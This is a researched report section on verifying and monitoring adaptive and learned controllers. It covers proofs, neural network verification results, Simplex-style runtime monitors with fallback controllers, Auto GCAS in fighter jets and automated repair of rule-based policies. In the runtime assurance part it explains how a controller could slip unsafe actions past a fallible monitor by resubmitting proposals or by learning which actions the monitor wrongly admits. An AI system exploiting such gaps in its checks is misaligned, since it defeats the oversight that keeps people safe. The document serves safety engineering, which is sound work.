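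In his 2011 slides, *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, Rushby doubted that anyone could write useful assumptions about damage. For example, part of a wing surface may have come off cleanly, or it may still be flapping. For ordinary flight, he suggested letting an adaptive controller work inside an envelope that a simpler, certified controller can protect, with a Lyapunov function as a guardrail. Engineers would then verify the envelope before deployment, but not the adaptive controller.

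According to Rushby, this could reduce certification work. A conventional aircraft may need as many as 30 sets of controller settings for different speeds, heights and weights, and each needs certification. If an adaptive controller supplied the performance, the certified controllers would only have to be safe, so fewer would be needed. But a badly damaged aircraft may have to leave the envelope to survive. In that case, Rushby would remove the guardrail, which would also remove the guarantee.

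Regulation adds a further difficulty, because safety assurance in civil aviation assumes that engineers can specify, predict and verify correct behavior before operation. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that does not represent FAA policy, noted that adaptive systems had worked in industrial plants and missile guidance but had not been used in civil aviation. It found that determining how existing software standards apply to adaptive systems is extremely difficult in general but possible for a specific system. Proofs are limited in a similar way, since each covers a stated range of changes in a stated model and cannot verify adaptive systems in general.

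### One proof for every policy that stays within bounds

Rushby's envelope has a counterpart for learned controllers. Fulton and Platzer's *Safe AI for CPS* describes a proof about a car approaching a fixed obstacle. The car may always brake, but it may accelerate only if it could still stop in time afterwards. The proof leaves the choice between permitted actions open, so it covers every way of choosing, including any that a reinforcement learning program later discovers.

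Suppose, for example, that the car travels at 20 meters per second and decides once a second whether to brake or accelerate. It can brake at 6 meters per second squared or accelerate at 2, and wind or slope can change either rate by 1. In the worst case, it needs 40 meters to stop. If it accelerates for one second first, it covers 21.5 meters, reaches 23 meters per second and needs another 52.9 meters to stop. The program must therefore brake unless the obstacle is more than 74.4 meters away. Beyond that distance, it can follow whatever policy it has learned.

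This works like the room example, but with a set of permitted actions instead of a range for k. The guarantee holds only if the equations of motion are accurate and something removes the forbidden actions from the program's options. Proving it also takes skilled work, because no algorithm can decide every statement of this kind. Developers therefore construct the proofs in a theorem prover, KeYmaera X, with partial automation.

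In *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, Mitsch proposes connecting such proofs to neural networks by dividing the task. A theorem prover shows that the envelope keeps the whole system safe indefinitely. A separate tool then shows that the network's output stays inside the envelope for every possible input, without analyzing the control loop. Since the first proof does not depend on the network's weights, only the second check has to be repeated when the weights change. Mitsch presents this as a framework with open problems, including how to extract a suitable envelope from a network.

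### What current tools can prove about neural networks

The second half of that plan, checking a network by itself, is the subject of an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools, with α,β-CROWN in first place. α,β-CROWN passes upper and lower bounds through the network layer by layer, and splits the problem into smaller cases when the bounds are too loose. The competition allows at most six hours for each set of related problems, which averages 3.6 minutes per problem in a set of 100.

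The scoring penalizes mistakes by the verifiers, which are programs too. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round their results. Near a limit, the rounding can decide whether an input counts as a violation. The organizers fixed the software and the computing platform so that everybody got the same verdict, but acknowledge that the verdict in such borderline cases always depends on the implementation.

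Verifying a network together with the system it controls is much harder than verifying the network alone. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools applied to 12 control problems. No controller had more than a thousand neurons or more than five hidden layers. In the selection below, "time covered" is the period of the system's operation that the requirement applies to, and the last column gives computing times.

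| Problem | Hidden layers | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps its distance when the car ahead slows | 5 of 20 neurons | 5 s | All four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Small drone climbs to a set height | 3 of 64 | 5 s | Two tools proved it, in 33 s and 58 min |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, standard training | 2 of 64 | 6 s | Two tools proved it, in 135 s and 412 s |
| Same task, trained to be robust | 2 of 64 | 6 s | All four tools proved it, in 2 to 33 s |
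| Spacecraft docks without exceeding a speed limit | 2 of 256 | 40 s | No proof for the full set of starting states |

All the controllers in the competition use fixed networks, including the first, a cruise controller of the kind that manufacturers call adaptive. The competition therefore measures how hard it is to verify controllers that don't adapt, and adaptation makes verification harder.

The attempted proof for the docking problem failed in the same way as the careless calculation for the room. Simulated runs looked stable, but the set computed by a tool called CORA grew until it was useless. Splitting the set of starting states helps up to a point. Another tool, CROWN-Reach, split the drone's starting states into 1,024 pieces for the proof that took 58 minutes. The results for the two robot controllers are more encouraging. Their designers trained the robust one on whole sets of states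 instead of single points, and CORA verified it about 180 times faster than the standard one. This directly supports the view, mentioned in the previous section, that engineers should design systems to be verifiable.

Progress in the closed-loop competition has been slow. The problems and hardware were the same as in 2025, and the tools settled essentially the same cases. The main gain was speed, as the time for one proof about a double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14. The longest period any tool verified for a problem's full set of starting states was 20 seconds. JuliaReach covered the docking problem's 40 seconds, but only after its developers halved the range of starting speeds. It is still roughly true, as Mitsch wrote in 2024, that guarantees from this method last "at most seconds" in practice, which is of little use for a flight of several hours.

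Two of the results show how much a proof can depend on details of the model. Three tools proved that a controller brings a single pendulum into its safe range, assuming the controller updates its output every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool modeled the controller as acting continuously and found a violation. In the other result, an aircraft collision-avoidance system advises a pilot, who chooses how sharply to follow the advice. For an aircraft descending at 22.5 feet per second, three tools proved the advice safe if the pilot always picks the middle of the permitted accelerations, but the aircraft come too close if the pilot always picks the worst one.

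### A learned ordering policy over a hundred days

Proofs can cover longer periods when the system's state can be described in whole numbers. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) verifies a neural network that orders blood platelets, which expire within five days. The model of the system uses demand figures from a regional blood bank in the Netherlands. Its state consists mainly of the day of the week, the pending order and the number of platelet units of each age.

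The method uses the same loop as before, but with a finite list of states instead of ranges. The tool starts from one state, runs the network to get an order, and adds every state that the day's demand could lead to. It repeats this for each new state until no more appear. The full model has 1,684,220 states, but the trained policy can reach only 5,209 of them. A model checker then computes exact probabilities for this smaller model. Because the tool runs the network on each state, it never has to bound the network's output, so it can handle three hidden layers of 256 neurons without difficulty.

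The trained policy had a 2.9 percent chance of running out of platelets within 200 steps, or 100 days, and a 1.1 percent chance of filling the store completely. At this scale Gross could also calculate the lowest chances any policy could achieve, which were 3 in 10 billion for running out and zero for a full store. The trained policy is about 90 million times likelier to run out than the best one, yet it would meet Gross's example requirement of "less than 5 percent". The calculation is exact, but somebody has to choose the threshold that determines whether the policy passes.

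Model checking also showed that in about half of the cases where the store runs out, stock goes straight from five or more units to zero. A person told to step in when stock falls below five would have no warning in those cases.

Fulton and Platzer argue against using probabilities for safety where a stronger guarantee is available, because a disturbance with a 5 percent chance will probably occur at some point on a long drive. No such guarantee is available to the blood bank. It can run out of platelets even under the best policy in the model, so its managers have to decide how much risk they accept. They would also need to consider that Gross used a full store as a proxy for potential waste. Platelets can expire in a half-empty store, and neither of the two main probabilities would show that waste.

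Gross froze the policy after training. If the policy kept learning, a single changed order could lead to states outside the 5,209, and the computed probabilities would no longer apply. In one experiment, Gross replaced every order of 14 units with an order of 6, and the tool had to rebuild the model to compute the new risk of running out. The risk fell only from 2.9 to 2.87 percent. Engineers could instead specify a range of permitted orders for each state and use the full model to compute the worst probability over every policy within those ranges. This would be equivalent to limiting k to between 0 and 0.5, but the full model soon becomes too big to analyze as stock levels and shelf lives grow.

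If the model is accurate, a proof made in advance can rule out limit violations. It can also rule out adaptation failures if something keeps the controller within the range the proof covers. Of the levels in the first section, this works for fixed controllers, parameters that stay within bounds, and switching among a known set of strategies. None of the proofs described here extends to a controller that rearranges its own components or changes its goal. Assumption failures can still occur, as the X-15's control surfaces and the pendulum's timing show. These proofs don't address requirement failures or authority failures, because a calculation over permitted orders takes the permission as given.

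## Runtime checks with a safe fallback controller

The proofs in the previous section hold only while the controller stays inside the range they cover. A monitor running alongside the controller can keep it there. The monitor checks each proposed action and, if the action fails, hands control to a simpler controller that engineers verified in advance. This arrangement is called *runtime assurance*, and the simpler controller is the *fallback controller*. The safety proof covers only the monitor and the fallback, so the main controller can be a neural network that changes every day.

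### The Simplex arrangement

The classic design is Simplex, which its inventors presented in the 1990s as a way to upgrade control software while a system is running. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe what happens in each control cycle:

1. The main controller, which nobody has verified, proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts the state that this action would lead to.
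3. The monitor checks whether the fallback could keep the system safe from that state onwards.
4. If it could, the proposed action goes ahead. If not, the fallback acts instead.

The monitor checks that the next state is in a safe set, the subset of states meeting the requirement from which the fallback can keep meeting it indefinitely. This set is an invariant of the kind described in the previous section. Checking only that the next state meets the requirement would not be enough, because a system can meet a requirement now and be certain to break it later. For example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time.

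The system starts in the safe set and stays there from one cycle to the next, because the monitor allows an action only if the next state is also in the set. If the monitor refuses an action, the fallback takes over from a state in the set and keeps the system there. As with Fulton and Platzer's proof about the car, this guarantee holds whatever the main controller chooses, so retraining does not require a new proof. An update can make the controller perform worse, but it cannot remove the safety property, because the monitor and the fallback enforce it.

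Engineers can compute the safe set before deployment, but for complicated systems the computation is often intractable or gives a much smaller set than necessary. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the fallback in every cycle and check that it reaches a known safe condition without breaking a limit on the way. For a car, that condition can be standing still. An airplane can't stop in mid-air, so its fallback may fly in circles, and a spacecraft may enter an orbit that keeps it clear of a nearby object without using its engines. Simulations of long maneuvers are less reliable because small errors in the model have more time to grow.

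This second method doesn't require anyone to verify the fallback in advance. Once the monitor has checked a complete plan that ends in a safe condition, the system can keep that plan in reserve and follow it if the fallback fails to produce a new one. Hobbs and colleagues point out that even a black-box program can therefore serve as the fallback.

### A braking example

The car from the previous section is approaching an obstacle at 20 meters per second and can accelerate at 2 meters per second squared or brake at 6. This time it updates its action every 0.1 seconds, and there is no wind or slope. The learned controller outputs a command to accelerate, and the fallback would brake until the car stops.

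In one cycle of acceleration, the car covers 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2.01 meters and reaches 20.2 meters per second. From that speed, the fallback needs 20.2²/(2 × 6) = 34.0 meters to stop the car. The monitor must therefore reject the proposal if the obstacle is less than about 36.0 meters away.

Suppose the obstacle is 40 meters away and the controller proposes to accelerate in every cycle. The monitor accepts this twice, which brings the car to 20.4 meters per second with 35.96 meters left. Accelerating for a third cycle and then stopping would take 37.4 meters, so the fallback brakes instead and stops the car 1.3 meters short of the obstacle. The car stays safe even though a better controller would have slowed down earlier.

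Now suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 meters per second squared. Stopping from 20.2 meters per second takes 51.0 meters, so the monitor should intervene below about 53.0 meters. But its environment model still contains the figure for a dry road, so it accepts the acceleration at just over 36.0 meters. The fallback then has 34.0 meters in which to stop, and the car hits the obstacle at

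√(20.2² − 2 × 4 × 34.0) ≈ 11.7 meters per second,

or about 42 kilometers per hour. The monitor did the calculation correctly and the fallback braked as hard as it could. This is an assumption failure, and no improvement to the learned controller would make the monitor's calculation right.

The obvious remedy is to assume that every road may be wet. The monitor then refuses acceleration below 53.0 meters, so on a dry road it falsely blocks acceleration between 36.0 and 53.0 meters. Allowing for ice, on which the car might brake at only 1 meter per second squared, would raise the distance to 206 meters. The car could hardly drive in traffic under that rule, so somebody has to decide which roads the model should include.

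### Barrier functions and shields

A Simplex monitor can only accept the proposal or switch to the fallback, so every intervention in the car is full braking. Control may also switch back and forth near the boundary, which is uncomfortable for passengers and wears out the brakes. Some designs prevent this by keeping the fallback in control until a separate release condition is met.

A filter based on a *control barrier function* intervenes more gradually. The barrier function h measures how much safety margin is left. It is zero at the edge of the safe set and positive inside it. For a car at speed v and distance d from the obstacle, a suitable choice is

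h = d − v²/(2 × 6),

which is the distance that would remain after full braking on a dry road. The filter picks the permitted action closest to the one proposed, where an action is permitted if

dh/dt ≥ −κh.

The margin may shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. The number κ sets how fast the controller may use it up. For the car, the condition becomes a ≤ 6(κh/v − 1), where a is the acceleration. With κ = 1 per second and a speed of 20 meters per second, the filter permits the following:

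| Distance to the obstacle | Margin h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 60.0 m | 26.7 m | 2 m/s², so no restriction |
| 53.3 m | 20.0 m | 0, so the car may hold its speed |
| 43.3 m | 10.0 m | −3 m/s², moderate braking |
| 33.3 m | 0 m | −6 m/s², full braking |

To brake this smoothly, the filter has to start intervening at 60 meters, while the Simplex monitor doesn't intervene until 36. With κ = 10, the filter would also start at about 36 meters, but its braking would be nearly as abrupt as the monitor's. Filters of this kind also need more computation than a switch, and the standard version requires a model in which the action enters the equations of motion linearly. A robust version imposes the condition for every disturbance the model allows. Without that, the filter would fail on the wet road just as the Simplex monitor did, because both rely on the same assumption,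 the 6 in the formula.

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually call such a check a *shield*. When a system has a finite number of states and actions, a shield can be a table that lists the permitted actions for each state. In the warehouse, stock must stay at 150 units or above and a week's sales can reach 120, so a Monday count of 200 requires an order of at least 70. The shield removes every smaller order and lets the learning program choose among the rest.

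A shield can also operate during training, when the program tries actions whose results it does not yet know. The common alternative is to reduce the program's reward when it takes an unsafe action. Hobbs and colleagues note that these penalties are hard to weight properly and do not guarantee safety in operation. They also say that researchers are still working out the best way to include a shield in training.

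### When the controller can change without a new proof

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a September 2026 preprint by Wan, Xie and colleagues, sets out when a safety guarantee still holds after the controller is replaced. It covers Simplex, barrier-function filters and shields as special cases. In each, a checker determines which actions are admissible, and the controller may take any of them.

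The whole set must be sound, meaning that the fallback can still keep the system safe after any action in it. The controller must also have no way to bypass the check. A direct connection to the brakes or motors would be a bypass, and so would a rule that waives the check whenever the controller reports high confidence, because a bad controller could always report high confidence.

If these conditions hold and engineers have certified the fallback, the probability that the system breaks its requirement at any time during a run is at most

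Γ + Σε_t + η.

Here Γ is the probability that the true state ever lies outside the range the monitor has estimated for it, ε_t is the probability that the check at step t admits an action that is unsafe for some state in that range, and η is the remaining risk that the safety case for the fallback is wrong. None of these depends on the controller, so the bound holds even if someone replaces the controller mid-run with one that has access to the true state and is designed to cause an accident. A poor controller triggers the fallback more often but does not raise the bound.

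Suppose Γ and η are each 0.001 and every check has a one-in-a-million chance of error. A car that decides ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so their error probabilities add up to 0.036 and the total bound is 3.8 percent an hour. If the check is a fixed calculation that allows only actions safe for the whole estimated range, every ε_t is zero and the bound falls to 0.2 percent. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend using statistics only to estimate the state. Errors still accumulate in that estimate; if a monitor tracks 13 quantities and each has an independent 95 percent chance of lying within its estimated range, the chance that all of them do is only 51 percent.

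Many systems check proposed actions one at a time with a fallible test, which does not meet the condition on the whole set. If the test wrongly admits 5 percent of unsafe actions, its errors are independent, and the controller submits unsafe proposals until one passes, the probability that an unsafe action gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent, within 10 tries and 92 percent within 50. This can happen without bad intent, because many planners generate another proposal after a refusal.

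The size of the effect depends on how the errors are related. If the test makes the same mistake on every proposal, ten tries are no worse than one. In the worst case, the error probabilities add up, and 20 tries make admission certain. An adaptive controller could produce a similar effect over weeks, even submitting one proposal at a time, if it learned which actions tend to pass, including some that the test passes by mistake.

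Wan and colleagues prove that a sound set is both necessary and sufficient for a limit on unsafe admissions that holds for every controller. They note that a sound set is not necessary for safety itself, because an action that the monitor cannot certify may still be harmless. The theory takes the certified fallback as given and covers a single checkpoint, so a system with several separate checks would need further analysis.

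### What the monitor cannot observe

The guarantee assumes that a monitor can have a low error rate, but sometimes the sensors do not supply enough information for that. Wan and colleagues prove a limit that applies to any rule for admitting actions. Consider the car 45 meters from the obstacle, where it is safe to accelerate on a dry road but not on a wet one. The limit is

α + β + δ ≥ 1.

- α is the probability that the monitor admits an unsafe action when the road is wet.
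- β is the probability that it refuses the acceleration when the road is dry.
- δ measures how well the available data distinguish the two roads. It is 0 if wet and dry roads produce data with the same probabilities, and 1 if the data always settle the question.

On the wet road, the monitor allows the acceleration with probability at most α. Its decision depends only on the data, so on the dry road this probability can be at most δ higher. The dry-road probability must also be at least 1 − β, so 1 − β ≤ α + δ.

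Suppose the camera barely registers a thin film of water, so that δ is 0.10. To keep α at 5 percent, the monitor must have a β of at least 85 percent, which means refusing at least 85 percent of the safe accelerations on dry roads at this distance. If it refused fewer, it would allow more than 5 percent of the accelerations on wet roads.

Better data can raise δ. For example, the car might tap its brakes to test the grip. If no test can distinguish the two roads, the operator can restrict the car to a track that is always dry, or the monitor can allow only actions that are safe on both roads. If no action is safe on both, the fallback has to take over. A human reviewer with the same camera image would face the same limit, so a person helps here only by adding information the monitor lacks, which a later section discusses.

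### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The best-documented system of this kind in use is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on US Air Force F-16 fighters in 2014. It protects aircraft from pilots' mistakes, so the pilot corresponds to the unverified controller in Simplex. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take in a fixed recovery maneuver, rolling until the wings are level and pulling up at five times the force of gravity. If that path, with a safety buffer, meets the ground on a digital terrain map, the system carries out the maneuver.

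Hobbs and colleagues describe an incident over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor ordered him over the radio three times to recover. During the third call, the system took over and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor was supervising and understood the danger, but he could not operate the aircraft's controls.

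The official counts of such rescues differ slightly. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, whereas Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. Neither count is dated, so one may be older. For the F-22, the Air Force and Lockheed Martin disagree about what counts as a rescue. According to The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022), the Air Force Safety Center regards all three activations between 2016 and 2021 as saves, but Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the software, is sure of only one.

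The laboratory also states that flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 percent of F-16 fatalities, and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of these. The 98 percent figure is an estimate, and a count of rescues cannot confirm it because the count leaves out crashes the system failed to prevent. Still, each confirmed rescue is direct evidence that an automatic check can prevent a crash when the pilot has not acted.

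Other operators are adopting the system. The laboratory says the system moved to the F-35 in 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported in September 2026 that the US Navy would begin fitting it to two more types of aircraft.

### False blocks and the cost of caution

Preventing collisions ranked third among the requirements for Auto GCAS, a collision-avoidance system, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues consider this order critical to the system's acceptance. During development, one pilot said that a single false fly-up, a recovery when there was no danger of a collision, would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The aircraft would then lose its protection against real collisions, so a false block could do more harm than interrupting one maneuver.

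To find out how late the system should act, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers concluded from the results that a recovery is not a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Waiting that long leaves little room for error in the terrain map or the predicted path. Pilots can choose a mode with smaller safety buffers for low flying, interrupt a recovery, or turn the system off. These options limit false blocks, but each also lets the pilot defeat the check.

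The system is also designed not to act during landing or aerial refueling, when the aircraft is too slow, or when a part it depends on has failed. The last rule prevents a faulty navigation unit from making the aircraft roll upside down and pull into the ground, but it also removes the protection whenever such a part fails. After a Taiwanese F-16V without Auto GCAS crashed into the sea in January 2026, a former instructor quoted in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) warned against blaming the missing system. He said Auto GCAS could not have worked either if the mission computer that supplies its data had failed.

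Two safety checks can also conflict. If an aircraft is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace, a design with separate monitors may avoid the ground first and break the airspace limit. Hobbs and colleagues describe an alternative that evaluates both dangers together and may find a maneuver that avoids both, but it costs considerably more and takes longer to develop.

Excessive caution can prevent the controller from doing its job, and so can a check that considers only immediate danger. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) says that existing monitors for self-driving cars focus on matters such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. It proposes also checking whether a command leaves the vehicle able to reach its remaining checkpoints within its remaining budget. For example, a delivery van may turn safely onto a clear road but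 no longer be able to make its last delivery. If nobody wrote down that the van must be able to complete its deliveries, this is a requirement failure.

### From pilots to learned controllers

Auto GCAS shows that a monitor with a fallback can work in service, but its record comes from human pilots, who rarely need it. A learned controller might trigger the fallback much more often. Suppose, for illustration, that a recovery succeeds 98 percent of the time and that failures are independent. A pilot who needs one recovery would have a 2 percent chance of crashing, while a controller that needs 50 would have a 64 percent chance of at least one crash. Hobbs and colleagues say that runtime assurance should add to confidence in the main controller, and that some confidence in that controller is still needed.

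This is consistent with Wan and colleagues' result that the bound holds for any controller, because their bound includes the risk that the fallback's safety case is wrong and requires engineers to limit that risk even for the worst controller. An estimate of that risk from flights with careful pilots may not hold for a program that spends most of its time near the edge of the safe set. Similarly, a monitor's error rate measured with one version of a controller may not hold for another version. The controller can change without a new proof only if the figures for the monitor and the fallback are valid for every controller.

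Flight tests of learned controllers would therefore have to report how often the fallback took over and how often it then failed, as well as whether the aircraft landed safely. The Auto GCAS figures cannot replace such tests. The standards organization ASTM has already published a standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft, which provides a route towards certification. Work on systems that include large language or vision models is at an earlier stage. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer with a learned controller, a monitor and a verified safe controller. The paper is a research agenda, and the open problems it lists include writing the specifications and keeping the models faithful to the real system.

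### When a person can be left out

A runtime monitor can block limit violations, including those that a controller update would otherwise cause. It can block an authority failure only if the permission is a written requirement that the monitor can check. The system can do without a person in individual decisions only if a safe fallback exists and the system can reach it in time.

Whether a safe fallback exists depends on the system and its surroundings. A car can usually stop, although stopping in a tunnel may create a new danger. An airplane can circle only until its fuel runs low. The badly damaged aircraft that Rushby discussed may have no safe fallback, because it may have to leave the verified envelope to survive.

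Using a person as the fallback makes the time limit harder to meet. If a driver needs two seconds to take over, the car in the example travels another 40 meters before anyone brakes, so the monitor must act at about 76 meters instead of 36. The handover can also go wrong. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020), in *Assured Autonomy*, warn that coordination between a system and its operator may introduce additional failures with serious safety consequences.

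Sometimes a fallback is safe only for a limited time. The lunar rover in the first section can leave the working power module in place and wait for authorization from Earth. This is safe as long as the outpost can manage without the failed module. After that, the monitor has no safe action to switch to.

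## Repairing a failed controller automatically and checking the repair

A fallback controller keeps the system safe when the main controller fails, but it does not correct the fault. Until the fault is corrected, the main controller will fail again in the same situations. A repair changes the controller's rules, so it is an adaptation and can break a property that the controller used to satisfy. An automatic procedure therefore has to find a change that fixes the failure and then check that the change has not caused a new one.

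### Garrone's protocol

Garrone makes the task manageable by working only with controllers that consist of readable rules and by allowing only a few kinds of change. The protocol has these steps:

1. An engineer writes the controller as a finite list of rules with an order of priority.
2. The controller runs in a simulator, and a program applies *diagnostic predicates* to the results. Each predicate is a yes-or-no test for one kind of failure, such as orders that swing too much.
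3. An explanation log records the reasons for the controller's decisions, which helps to trace a failure to a rule.
4. The program looks up the failure in a prepared list of edits. It may add a rule, delete a rule or change the priority of the rules.
5. The program tests the edited controller on simulated cases that played no part in choosing the edit. This is *held-out evaluation*.
6. If the edited controller misses a threshold or breaks a guardrail, which is a limit on something the repair must not damage, the program rejects the edit.

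The held-out cases can use new seeds or cloned starting states. A seed is the number a simulator uses to generate random events, so a new seed produces, for example, a new history of sales. A cloned starting state is a copy of a saved situation. If the old and edited controllers start from the same copy and face the same events, any difference in their results comes from the edit.

Garrone tried the protocol on a simplified simulation of a company that buys stock with limited money. No single edit fixed the failures caused by a lack of resources. Some edits partly fixed a failure, but the protocol rejected them because they broke a threshold or guardrail. One edit succeeded, fixing the volatile orders that had appeared when Garrone removed a smoothing rule.

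The successful repair is weaker evidence than the rejections. Garrone caused the failure by removing one rule, so he already knew that adding one rule could fix it. Faults that arise in service may take several edits to fix, or may need a rule that is not on the list. The rejections show that the protocol can screen out a change that looks like an improvement, which a reviewer would otherwise have to do.

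### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The warehouse normally sells 100 units a week and has 200 in stock on Monday morning, before the order arrives. The controller applies the first rule whose condition holds:

- Emergency rule: if stock is below 180, order enough to bring it up to 300.
- Top-up rule: in all other cases, order enough to bring stock up to three times last week's sales.

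An update has just deleted the rule that smoothed orders. One week, sales rise from 100 to 110. The next Monday, stock is 190 and the top-up rule aims for 330, so the controller orders 140 units. Sales return to 100, and the next order is 70, after which orders return to 100. The diagnostic predicate checks that the ratio R, defined in the section on requirements, does not exceed 2. R is the total change in orders divided by the total change in sales. Orders changed by 40, 70 and 30 and sales by 10 and 10, so R = 7 and the controller fails. The log shows that the top-up rule produced both unusual orders.

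The list of edits includes an averaging rule, which orders the average of the last two weeks' sales if stock is below 250. The program tries four edits from the same starting state, running each through one week with sales of 110 and, separately, three weeks with sales of 150. The guardrail is that stock must never fall below 150.

| Edit | R after the week of 110 | Lowest stock in the weeks of 150 | Result |
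|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the top-up rule | 76 | 50 | Rejected |
| Put the top-up rule before the emergency rule | 7 | 150 | Rejected |
| Add the averaging rule in first place | 0.5 | 125 | Rejected |
| Add the averaging rule in second place | 0.5 | 150 | Goes on to the held-out test |

Deleting the top-up rule leaves the controller with no instruction when stock is 180 or more, so it alternates between ordering nothing and ordering about 200. Putting the averaging rule first stops the swings, but in the busy weeks this rule overrides the emergency rule and orders 125 units when the warehouse needs 150. If the averaging rule is second, it acts only when there is no emergency.

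A program that checked only R would have accepted both versions of the averaging rule. Smoothing generally has this side effect. *Binomial Smoothing for Inventory and Information Control in Supply Chains* (2026) compares several ways of averaging past demand and finds that they make a retailer's orders easier for the manufacturer to predict but the retailer's own stock more volatile. Someone therefore has to know which quantities a repair is likely to make worse, and the guardrails for the repair have to include them.

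### What thirty clean runs show

Suppose the repaired controller passes 30 runs on new seeds. This test proves nothing about runs the simulator did not generate. By the formula in the first section, 30 clean runs still allow a failure rate of up to about 9.5 percent at 95 percent confidence. If each run covers a year of trading, a controller that breaks a limit once every 20 years on average would pass the test about 21 percent of the time.

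The evidence becomes weaker when the program tries many repairs. A repair that fails in 10 percent of runs has a 4.2 percent chance of passing 30 of them. If the program tests 20 such repairs, each on its own set of seeds, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.042)²⁰ ≈ 58 percent.

The same effect occurs when a planner resubmits actions until a fallible monitor admits one. Each repair would need 57 clean runs to bring the chance across all 20 repairs back below 5 percent. The program also must not use the held-out results in its search. If it uses them to choose the next edit, it needs new held-out seeds for the final test.

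Testing with more random seeds cannot correct an error in the simulator. If the simulator makes every delivery arrive on time, no seed will produce a late one. Held-out evaluation can therefore detect failures to adapt under simulated conditions, but it misses failures caused by false assumptions that are both built into the simulator and held by the controller's designers.

The choice of measurement can also hide a bad repair. *When Aggregate Alignment Misleads* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) studies this problem in a hotel pricing simulator. A program edits a pricing policy without knowing what an expert would charge in each situation. It receives only summaries of how the policy's prices differ from those of a benchmark policy across periods, vacancy levels and market segments. A policy could match the benchmark's spread of prices in one of these groups, and so pass a threshold on the summary,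 while charging high prices on quiet nights and low prices on busy ones.

### Proving a plan again after each change

When engineers have a finite model of the system, a program can examine every possible run rather than only a sample. Diana Gordon's *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* describes agents that repeat this kind of check whenever they learn something. Each agent's plan is a finite-state automaton, a set of states with conditions for moving between them.

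In her example, a rover on another planet collects samples and hands them to a second rover, which delivers them to a lander. The delivery rover must never deliver while the lander is transmitting to Earth. This requirement involves two machines, so the model checker has to examine their combined plan even if only one of them has changed. The combined plan grows exponentially with the number of agents.

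An agent in the field may not have time for a full check, so Gordon looked for changes that don't need one. Suppose the lander's transmitter breaks and the lander deletes "transmit" from its options. Every remaining sequence of actions was possible before, so the earlier proof covers it and the requirement still holds. But adding an option creates new sequences, and one might combine a delivery with a transmission. For these changes, Gordon developed checks that re-examine only the affected part of the plan. In her experiments, one check was up to half a billion times faster than rechecking the whole plan.

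A proof that deleting an action is safe does not show that the shorter plan is useful. Without its "transmit" action, the lander obeys the rule about deliveries but transmits nothing. Gordon also gives no method for repairing a plan that fails the check, though the counterexample can guide the agent to a different change.

She chose automata over lists of rules because rules interact in complex ways, which makes rule lists very hard to verify. The averaging rule is a small example, since its effect depended on which rule came before it. Anyone who wants to replace the held-out test in Garrone's protocol with a proof has to deal with these interactions.

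### Repairing learned policies

Cascioli, Jain and colleagues, in *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, combine repair and proof for a type of learned controller. Their policies consist of a set of decision trees. Each tree gives every available action a score, and the policy takes the action with the highest total. Their program repeats four steps:

1. It runs the policy many times, steering chance events towards trouble, to find runs that end in failure. Programmers call this fuzzing.
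2. In each of these runs, it finds the *fault*, the decision that took the system from a state where safety was still certain to be achievable to one where it was not. A car may stop correctly at many red lights before it drives too fast, and only the last decision needs repair.
3. It changes the scores in the trees as little as possible, under the condition that the policy takes a different action in every faulty state found so far.
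4. When fuzzing finds no more faults, a verifier searches for any remaining unsafe run.

The verifier proved the final policy safe in 6 of the 21 planning problems in the main results. In most of the others, the policy became safer but the verifier ran out of time or memory. One of the six is an abstract version of a logistics task at Airbus. The original policy could fail from every starting state, and the program had to collect 2,574 faults before the verifier found no unsafe run. Computing the repairs alone took 45 hours.

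In the same task, Cascioli and colleagues also tried a simpler repair that corrected only those 2,574 decisions. The repaired policy could still fail from every starting state. A repair can correct every recorded failure and still be useless in the next similar situation, so a protocol has to include tests on new cases.

Testing can miss faults that verification finds. In a problem about a truck on icy roads, fuzzing stopped finding faults while an unsafe run was still possible from 29 percent of the starting states used for evaluation. The verifier then found an unsafe run and, after one more round of repair, proved the policy safe.

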